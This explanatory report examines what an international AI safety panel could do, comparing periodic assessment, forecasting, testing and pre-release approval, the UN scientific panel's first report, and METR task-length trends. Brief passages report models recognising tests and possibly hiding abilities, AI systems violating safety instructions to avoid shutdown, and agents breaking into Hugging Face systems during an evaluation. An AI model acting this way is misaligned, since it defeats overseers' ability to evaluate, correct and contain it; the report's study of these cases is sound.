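# What an International Panel on AI Safety Could Do: From Periodic Assessment to Approving Frontier Models Before Release

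## The proposed panel and the functions at issue

An international panel on AI safety is a standing body of experts from many countries who work on the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists, company leaders and governments have proposed such bodies since 2023, but they disagree on what one should do. Some want it to review research and tell governments how fast the technology is moving. Others want it to set standards and verify what companies do. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders of some twenty countries asked UN members to explore this idea. The most far-reaching version would let the panel decide whether a model can be released, as a drug regulator does for medicines. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants an independent authority to have this power, according to Tom's Guide's *We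 would have been better off never developing it*.

The purpose of such a panel settles most of its design. A panel that summarises published papers needs time, good editors and a reputation for fairness. To decide whether a company may release a model, it would need access to the model before release and a law that makes the company obey.

### The proposal of October 2023

The best-known early proposal was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC runs no laboratories. Its authors review published research and report what is known and what is still uncertain. In the opinion piece *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman (2023) and his co-author Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed the same arrangement for AI, to be called the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS).

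Suleyman and Schmidt thought lawmakers were about to regulate AI without understanding it, so they proposed a panel to answer factual questions: which models exist, what they can do, who is deploying them and where, and what they might be able to do in three years. Computer scientists would run it, not diplomats or political appointees. The panel would do no primary research and propose no policies, because they thought a more active role would create conflicts of interest. They expected it to be cheap.

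The analogy with climate is weakest on the supply of evidence. Climate scientists mostly publish their work, whereas companies do much of the leading work in AI and can keep it to themselves. Suleyman and Schmidt recognized this and hoped that a trusted body would create an expectation that companies report to it, even before any law required them to. That depends on companies choosing to cooperate. If a company held back, the panel would collect whatever was public, which would leave it knowing roughly what a diligent outsider already knows. Their piece also proposes no way to check a company's account of its own model.

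The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), on 27 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit. The proposal listed seven design principles. The panel should draw experts from around the world, be led by scientists, and confine itself to safety and security, leaving other questions about AI to other forums. It should have stable funding, so that no funder could influence its analysis, and it should avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority. It should advance internationally recognised benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for comparing models. Finally, it should be impartial, which the proposal unusually explained as protecting companies' intellectual property so that all the major players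 would feel comfortable sharing detailed information with the panel. One of the paper's seven authors was Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, so the design came partly from the industry that the panel would assess.

The proposal described the panel's work as "purely fact-finding", but only "initially". The only thing it said about what might come later was that success could open the way to further cooperation. The principle against regulatory authority has no such time limit, so the most likely reading is that the panel could widen its research without ever becoming a regulator.

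Even the first stage went a little beyond the climate model, because Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to help produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed. Devising a measure is research, which the previous week's opinion piece had ruled out, and a measure that governments adopt soon works as a standard. The authors left funding, governance and the danger of politicisation for further discussion.

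Since the proposal was made, the UN General Assembly has created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, through a resolution of 26 August 2025. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first thematic brief. A separate review of the research, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the British summit. Both the panel and the report inform governments and leave the decisions to them.

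### Frontier models, evaluations and safety institutes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering a question about chemistry. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, pointed out that models considered "frontier" a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Anyone who writes a rule for frontier models therefore has to keep updating the definition of which models it covers.

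Developers train a model on very large amounts of data and then test it to find out what it can do, because they do not program its abilities directly. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To learn whether a model can break into a computer network, an evaluator might build a mock network, set the model the task many times and count the successes. To learn what the model tends to do, she might give it an ordinary office task with a forbidden shortcut and see how often it takes the shortcut. To learn what someone could make it do, she might write requests designed to get round its refusals.

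How much an evaluator learns about a model depends on her access. Through the public product, she can only test the model with the company's filters in place. If the company cooperates, she can turn the filters off and start testing before the release date.

Some governments have an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Official names vary; the British one is called the AI Security Institute. When Emmanuel Macron convened governments and companies remotely in November 2026, the British and Japanese prime ministers both pointed to their own institutes' expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

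Suleyman and colleagues expected a network of safety institutes to do research directly, while IPAIS spread validated findings and built consensus around them. This division of labour is sensible, but the panel would work from the literature rather than the models, so it would know only what the institutes may publish about unreleased models.

### Telling the functions apart

It is more useful to ask what evidence a body uses, what it produces, and whom its output binds than to rely on its name. "Assessment," for example, can mean a survey of the literature or an examination that ends with permission to sell a product.

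Evidence can be published or first-hand. Published evidence includes research papers, public data and the documents that companies release alongside their models, and any competent reader can check how a panel uses it. First-hand evidence comes from the panel's own tests, confidential company files or accident reports. The panel can get this evidence only if others give it access, and it has to keep some of what it learns secret, which makes its conclusions harder for outsiders to verify.

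The panel could produce a report, a standard, a test result or a decision. For models that can help an attacker break into networks, a report would describe how this ability has grown across the industry. A standard would set out how every developer should test for it, and might include a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability that triggers an agreed duty or response. A test result would give one model's score. A decision would permit or forbid the company to release that model.

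Whether the panel's output binds anyone depends mostly on law outside the panel. A report binds nobody, though it can embarrass a government into acting. A standard is voluntary until a legislature or treaty gives it force, or until a large customer refuses to buy products that don't meet it. Even a refusal of permission would not stop a company from releasing its model if no state will enforce it.

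The table applies these questions to the functions proposed for a panel. The last column assumes that states have passed the necessary laws.

| Function | Evidence the body uses | What it produces | Whom the product binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic assessment | Published research | Report | Nobody |
| Forecasting and early warning | Published trends, plus whatever companies disclose | Forecast or warning | Nobody, unless a rule attaches a duty to the warning |
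| Setting standards and capability thresholds | Published research and earlier test results | Standard | Developers or states, once a law or treaty adopts it |
| Testing models | First-hand, through access to the model | Test result | Nobody |
| Recording incidents | First-hand reports from developers and users | Record or alert | Nobody, though a law may oblige developers to report |
| Scientific opinion on a specific case | The developer's file and first-hand tests | Formal finding | Nobody directly; another body decides on the strength of it |
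| Pre-market approval | First-hand evidence, which the developer must supply | Decision on a model | The developer |
| Jurisdictional certification | A state's laws and its record of enforcing them | Decision on a state | The state, and its developers through national law |

Pre-market approval means that a developer may not release a product until an authority has reviewed the evidence and consented. It places the burden of proof on the developer, so the authority refuses consent if the evidence is poor. An institute that can only test may run the same tests on the same model, find something alarming, and still have no power to delay the release.

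Jurisdictional certification, which is less familiar, means that an international body examines whether a state regulates AI adequately and leaves oversight of individual models to that state's regulator.

### Two earlier classifications

Before IPAIS had a name, Ho and colleagues identified in a 2023 paper eight things that international bodies might do about "advanced AI", meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems. Four concern science and technology: doing or supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting norms and standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power.

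The paper then grouped these functions into four imagined institutions, each with precedents in other fields. The one closest to IPAIS is a Commission on Frontier AI, which would convene experts to establish what science can say about the technology. The paper described its purpose as worthwhile in most circumstances but gave reasons to doubt that it could build a consensus. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with climate science, where the climate panel's most recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. State-nominated experts would also lack the protection from political pressure that a mature science gives. The paper suggested that a smaller, less official advisory panel might do better if speed mattered most.

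An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they did. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The remaining two institutions would make or distribute things rather than judge them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire AI systems for societies that the market serves badly, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and access to models to work on technical safety. The project's main difficulties would be getting that access and justifying taking good safety researchers away from the companies that have the models.

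This scheme has no separate heading for approval before release. Ho and colleagues defined monitoring compliance as conducting audits and evaluations and issuing certifications or licences. That definition links a test result to a decision, whereas the table above separates the two. Evaluation also falls under safety research, since researchers need to measure dangerous abilities. The technical work may be identical under both headings, but they differ in whether anyone can lose permission to do something because of the results.

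The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a group of experts from government, business, universities and civil society, published a second classification in December 2023. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) listed seven functions and arranged them by institutional "hardness", which is roughly the amount of formal authority that each requires:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it implies.
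2. Make national and regional governance efforts compatible, and ground them in international norms.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Facilitate the development and use of AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Promote cooperation on talent, computing power, data and shared models.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
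7. Secure compliance and accountability on the basis of norms.

The advisers envisioned an assessment function like the IPCC's but much faster, with findings "say every six months". They were cautious about compliance, and wrote that they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level.

They also broke the seven functions into fifteen smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to establish. Research and analysis would need 6 to 12 months, setting standards 12 to 24, and enforcement, emergency response and verification 36. The shorter estimates now look optimistic, since even the scientific panel, one of the easy tasks, was not created by the General Assembly until some twenty months after the report came out.

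Some of the fifteen tasks are in odd categories. For example, the UN AI Advisory Body listed "risk classification", which means placing existing and upcoming AI models on a scale from low or no risk to "untenable", under research and analysis, as a job for the first year. But nobody can grade an upcoming model from the published literature. The task belongs with testing, because graders would need access to the model before release and a public grade of "untenable" would be a finding about one company's product. None of the fifteen tasks involves approving individual models before release.

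### Why the functions do not form a ladder

Neither Ho and colleagues nor the UN AI Advisory Body said that a panel must follow the path that an ordering from soft to hard suggests, in which it starts by writing reports, earns trust, moves on to standards and testing, and one day issues licences. Ho and colleagues wrote that the functions could be divided among organisations in multiple ways, and that existing institutions might fill some of the roles. The Advisory Body wrote that individual institutions or a network of them could carry out its seven functions, and it declined to propose any single model.

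The table also gives reasons to doubt that the functions form a single progression, because a body can have considerable authority with very little access to models, or the reverse. Testing requires close access to a model but binds nobody. Certifying a state binds that state, even though the certifiers may never examine a model.

The functions depend on one another's products, but one organisation does not have to supply them all. A regulator that approves models needs test results, the testers need agreed methods, and the people who write the methods need research. A drug regulator, for example, relies on medical journals and trials run by others. There is a case for combining some functions. Ho and colleagues grouped theirs partly because they saw synergies among them, and with so few qualified people available, separate bodies may end up competing for the same staff. But a panel that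 acquires power over releases may become less useful as an assessor, because companies have less reason to talk freely to scientists who can stop them from selling their products. This is presumably one reason why the IPAIS proposal keeps the panel out of regulation.

Some functions can also begin without a panel. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten AI companies signed a declaration, the Paris call, in November 2026. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models and to give early warnings, but the signatories created no new international body to do the testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

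## Periodic assessment of the research

The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report already review the research on AI, much as the IPCC does for climate. It is hard to write an assessment that scientists will endorse and governments will use, and to finish it before the facts change.

### From scope to publication

Somebody first has to decide what the assessment will cover. At the IPCC, governments help define the questions, as Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The International AI Safety Report covers only the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The UN's scientific panel has to cover the opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI, so its members write about crop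 forecasts and children's toys as well as losing control of a model.

The panel's authors need expertise, but readers will also consider their nationalities and employers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition, drew on more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts kept full discretion over the content.

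The authors then search the literature. In an older science, most of what they find has been peer reviewed, but AI researchers often post papers online before review, and companies publish test results on their own websites. The UN panel's first report has 386 numbered references, a few of them duplicates, including many unreviewed papers, several company web pages and at least one news story. Much of the recent evidence exists in no other form, so the authors could hardly leave such material out, but they have to judge its quality themselves.

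Working groups usually write the drafts, each on its own subject. Reviewers then comment and the authors revise. The IPCC also sends its drafts to governments, and its reports take years partly because so many groups handle them.

An assessment also has to show ministers how far they can rely on each finding. The IPCC does this by assigning probabilities to ordinary words, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Few questions about AI have enough data to support such numbers. The UN panel used a less precise but honest method in its first report, listing whole subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

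Finally, the assessments differ in who approves the text. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers by consensus, so one determined government can delay a sentence. For the two AI assessments, the experts decide the final text.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cycle length** | Six to seven years | About a year (January 2025, February 2026), with interim updates | One year, with thematic briefs in between |
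| **Authorship** | Scientists, in large teams | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 members serving in a personal capacity |
| **Role of governments** | They help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries | They nominate an advisory panel; the experts control the content | They appoint the members and hear updates, but do not approve the text |
| **Permitted output** | Assessments that inform policy without prescribing it | A synthesis of evidence without specific policy recommendations | One annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, including briefs; nothing on military AI |

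None of the three recommends policy. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) that the Safety Report does not, and the UN panel's founding resolution bars that panel from doing so. The three differ mainly in what governments do between the first draft and the last.

The Safety Report and the UN panel overlap, and Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* while the UN was still designing its process. The paper credits the British-led report with accomplishing a great deal quickly, but points to its narrow scope, limited participation and short initial mandate. It also warns that the impacts of AI are harder to measure than those of climate change and more entangled in geopolitics. The UN panel has a wider membership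 and a standing mandate, but it has to agree on far more subjects.

### The UN panel's mandate and its members

In Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks the panel to synthesise and analyse "existing research". The resolution gives the panel no right to demand documents from companies and no role in testing models. Members serve for three years and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

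Several rules are meant to keep the panel impartial. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees may not join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. The resolution requires only disclosure and does not say which interests would disqualify a candidate.

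Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed them, and the Secretary-General submitted a single list of 40 names to the General Assembly.

The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the names. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, she also said that her country would not "cede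 authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank.

Countries cede no authority to the panel, so the American objection seems more like a warning about what might follow. The objection could still harm the panel, because most of the leading models come from American companies, and a government that rejects the panel is unlikely to press those companies to help it. Two Americans are still members, since they sit as individuals.

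### What the first report found

In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test of doctoral-level science, the best models now answer about 95% of questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. The panel also cited a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

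The findings about measurement matter most for designing an international panel. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. The panel compared this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess to a common standard, and concluded that for AI "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Some developers have held back models that crossed a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

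Even a willing tester faces new problems. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training. On a growing number of benchmarks, they score too highly for the results to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and such a model might hide a dangerous ability, whether or not it was instructed to. The panel concluded that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, and not only the model.

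Much of the report deals with who makes AI and who benefits from it. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies accounted for 91% of the total. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. AI works poorly or not at all in most of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which several million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

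The panel gave the name "evidence dilemma" to the position of governments, which need evidence before they make large decisions but may find that it arrives too late to be of use. The phrase describes the panel's own position as well. Its members listed seven subjects on which the evidence is uneven or insufficient:

- whether gains in productivity on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy;
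- how AI will change the labour market;
- how far AI helps non-state groups to misuse biology and chemistry;
- how much energy, water and material AI consumes over its life cycle;
- what effects the global supply chain has, from mining to the disposal of hardware;
- whether existing governance instruments work;
- how individual people's use of AI adds up to effects on society.

The gap on biology and chemistry is the most troubling of these for a body concerned with safety. Studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed for a biological or chemical attack, but the panel could not say how large the risk is or under what conditions it might lead to a deliberate pandemic. The panel is also barred from military subjects, so it treats misuse of biology or chemistry as outside its mandate wherever it touches the military domain.

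The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for a meeting of governments in New York that May, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Before then, its members want to consult outside experts more widely and publish briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

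### Speed and review

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. At the launch briefing, its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. No scientific body could have put a report that broad through several rounds of outside review in that time, and the panel described it as a foundation for wider consultation later.

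Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations describes a trade-off between speed and scrutiny. The IPCC's assessment cycle is notoriously long, but it allows the extensive review that makes the reports hard to attack. The UN panel reports every year to keep up with the technology. Between reports, it can publish thematic briefs, which receive even less scientific scrutiny.

The panel could not simply copy the IPCC, because AI is changing too quickly. If the length of task that an AI system can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows between threefold and eightfold in a year and, even at the slower rate, more than a thousandfold in six years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a report that took six years to write would describe systems that nobody used any more.

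A yearly report can be out of date on publication too. Ressa said at the launch that the figures ran only to May, which already felt "like a while ago". The research behind the figures is often older. Bengio told reporters that studies of AI and jobs take one or two years, during which the systems keep improving. The report compares a study that found a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI with a Danish study that found almost no effect. Both date from 2025, so neither could capture the effects of 2026 models on employment.

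The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI answers this objection by updating its assessment in pieces. It had an early chance to try this in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation at OpenAI. In July the panel had cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. By 21 September it had published a brief on the break-in, and Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

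The brief came out in time to reach world leaders gathering in New York, but as an advance unedited version. It limited the danger of haste by separating what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. That is probably the best a fast assessment can do. Some findings also go out of date sooner than others. A benchmark score may be current for a few months, while the finding that developers control most of the test data will hold until the law or company practice changes. A panel could therefore reserve its slow review for longer-lasting findings and publish benchmark scores as provisional.

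### Independence and government ownership

Governments are more likely to act on findings they helped produce, but scientists are more credible when governments are not involved in writing the text. The IPCC manages this tension by having experts assess the evidence and governments approve the summary. This arrangement takes time and causes disputes, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

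The UN panel's founders leaned towards independence after a dispute. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel will set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets such rules. After the vote in February, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the result.

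*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a middle course while the resolution was still in draft. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, would consider it. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent. Changing the wording would require a two-thirds majority of the council, or 27 votes if every state took part. Approving the whole report would require the same majority if the council could not reach consensus.

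The rule is meant partly to save time. A single government could no longer block a sentence or hold up the text, as it can under the IPCC's consensus rule, and governments that had voted for a report would be more likely to publicise it and use it. But a two-thirds vote would also allow 27 governments to write in a sentence that the scientists reject. Such a majority is easy to imagine on a question like how much the current leaders in AI should worry the rest of the world. Fourteen governments could also withhold approval from the entire report. If states were to adopt the plan, they would do better to keep the footnotes and drop the power to amend.

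In the end they adopted neither. The General Assembly appoints the panel's members and may question the co-chairs up to twice a year, but it does not vote on the report. This protects the text from changes by governments, but it also leaves them free to ignore the report because none of them has endorsed it.

The panel's independence also depends on who pays for it and who runs its office. Under the resolution, it relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) reports that the money and other support came from Germany, Japan, Spain and one foundation, the Omidyar Network. No AI company is on the list, but with only four donors, losing any one would noticeably reduce the panel's support.

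According to Oweke, governments had not wanted the UN's digital technologies office to coordinate the panel's secretariat, because UN bodies compete for money and mandates in this field. The office coordinates it anyway, with rapporteurs from several other agencies. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance.

### Whether the consensus is real

The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written after the British summit of 2023, opposes the very idea of synthesising the research. It repeats three criticisms of the IPCC: that its reports are too pessimistic and play down uncertainty, that pressure to conform marginalises sceptics, and that governments fill the author teams with scientists who share their views. It argues that a panel on AI would have the same faults.

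The charge of pessimism fits the UN panel poorly if Ressa's description of the drafting is accurate. She said that 40 people from different backgrounds do not drift towards the most alarming claim, because contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Such a process would tend to understate the risks by leaving out dangers that a well-informed minority takes seriously, which is a real weakness in a report about rare and severe risks.

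Groupthink is harder to rule out. Members affirm only "broad" agreement with the report and need not endorse every point, so a reader cannot tell which findings divided them. The two AI assessments are also not fully independent. The same scientist leads both groups, and the UN panel cited the International AI Safety Report when it wrote that safety depends on developers' goodwill and when it described the evidence dilemma. A government that finds either claim in both documents is therefore reading the same judgement repeated, not a second assessment that confirms it.

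Morse and colleagues proposed a useful remedy, which is to include every credible position on a disputed question. The UN panel has done this in places, as when it reported that economists' forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI. The panel could go further and publish signed minority opinions, which would take little extra work and would put the views of both sceptics and pessimists on record.

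One concern is that governments will choose friendly scientists, a complaint Ukraine made about one of the panel's 40 members. The limit of two members per nationality prevents any single state from dominating the panel, but it does less to stop like-minded states from nominating like-minded people. The disclosures of interest therefore matter, and the published procedures that Britain asked for would matter too.

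McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel's questions are political before anyone collects evidence, because somebody has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk. He thinks the panel adopted the UN's long-standing assumption that AI should spread everywhere, although its spread could deepen poorer countries' dependence on a few large companies.

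Bengio argues in defence that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that truth suffers when people mix them. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had made no recommendation about an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio answered that this was not the panel's role, and that recommendations would make its work "very politicized". He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example of what to avoid.

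His distinction is sound, but the report does not always keep to it. The panel called a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option" and said that proactive investment was needed for AI to serve more languages and cultures. Both statements are mild and agree with what the UN already wanted. The panel seems to have withheld advice most strictly where governments disagree most, as they do about approval before release. McNeil is therefore partly right, since a ban on recommendations cannot make the choice of subjects neutral.

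### Evidence in the hands of companies

A synthesis can only be as good as the research available to it, and companies hold much of that research, as Suleyman and Schmidt recognised in 2023. The UN panel cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke doubts that the panel can fully shield its members from the industry's influence, and notes that critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

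One response would be to exclude people who work in the industry. Morse and colleagues would bar them from the main committee but allow up to three in each working group, and would add an advisory council of companies. They argue that people in the industry know the most about what the systems can do, and may share more of it if the panel meets them regularly. This is reasonable, but there is a limit to what they can share. A company scientist on the panel can warn her colleagues that a published result is misleading, but she probably cannot show them the confidential evidence that proves it.

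Outside research offers a partial check on developers' claims. The panel drew its benchmark scores from independent organisations that track many companies' models, and its labour-market evidence from university economists. For questions about unreleased models, or about how people use the released ones, there is often no outside research to cite. Ressa told reporters that everyone else "gets what they choose to share", and she called for independent evaluators to have access that protects users' privacy. Under its present mandate, the panel can only mark clearly which findings rely on developers' own claims.

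### Effects on policy

At the launch, a reporter from the French news agency AFP told the co-chairs that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science of climate change and that it had not worked. She asked why describing AI should work any better.

The record on climate is more mixed than she suggested. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN's framework convention on climate change two years later. Oweke counts climate and biodiversity as fields where assessments have helped to spur collective action. But a report's effect is hard to separate from that of the campaigns, elections and disasters around it, and emissions kept rising long after governments accepted the science.

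There is still little public evidence that either AI assessment has changed a law. Governments have paid for the Safety Report and asked for a second edition, which suggests that they find it useful, but that is a low standard. The UN panel has been publishing only since July 2026. Its members noted that more than 40 types of AI governance instrument already exist and that few come with any measure of whether they work; the assessments lack one too.

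Bengio replied to the reporter that the UN had given the political work to a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet once a year. Ressa said the "prescribing" would happen there. The resolution gives the Dialogue a more limited role than that. The meeting lasts up to two days, includes a presentation of the panel's report, and ends with a summary by the co-chairs. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology.

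That review takes place during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and governments may use it to decide whether the panel continues. The members will therefore deliver their first comprehensive report, including any findings about the leading AI powers, a few months before those powers and other governments can vote on the panel's future.

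## Forecasting progress and giving early warning

Forecasting requires a panel to make claims about models that nobody has built yet, and to make them specific enough to be proved wrong, whereas a panel that reviews research can judge results after they are published. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted their panel to make forecasts too, and Suleyman wrote of estimated timelines and an "early-warning function". The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it can summarise published forecasts. It is less clear whether it could ask its own 40 members for probabilities, since their answers would be new evidence.

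### Three methods

Trend extrapolation starts from a series of dated measurements, all made in the same way. The forecaster fits a curve to them and extends it to estimate the value at a future date. This takes little work, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the forecaster has to assume that whatever drove the trend will continue, and can forecast only the quantity that was measured.

In structured expert elicitation, an organiser writes questions precise enough for an outsider to settle later, asks each participant separately for a probability or a range of dates, and collects their reasons. The answers are usually summarised by their median. Participants often include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Elicitation can cover events with no past trend to extrapolate, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In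 a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Two days later, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

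Forecasters can use scenarios to estimate what would follow from given assumptions. The same survey described one world in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. It then asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. For the period to 2100, the median expert estimate was 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. These figures show how much the estimated risk depends on the speed of progress, but not how likely each world is. Scenarios can also help to show where forecasters disagree. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with the institute on a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters forecast the effects of several hypothetical test results, so that the organisers could see where they disagreed most.

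### Extrapolating from METR's task lengths

METR also produces the best-known trend in the field. It gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. It then fits this curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. It measures difficulty, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as how long an AI system can work alone.

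In January 2026, METR (2026) published an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d days, it reaches 320 × 2^(365/d) minutes a year later. METR gave three values for d, depending on how far back the fit starts. The last column below repeats the calculation with each end of the confidence interval as the starting value.

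| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | With METR's interval for the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |

The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest, though the gap does not come from an error. A forecaster who thinks AI development changed in kind around 2024 will prefer 93 hours, and one who distrusts short data series will prefer 19. Forecasts also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

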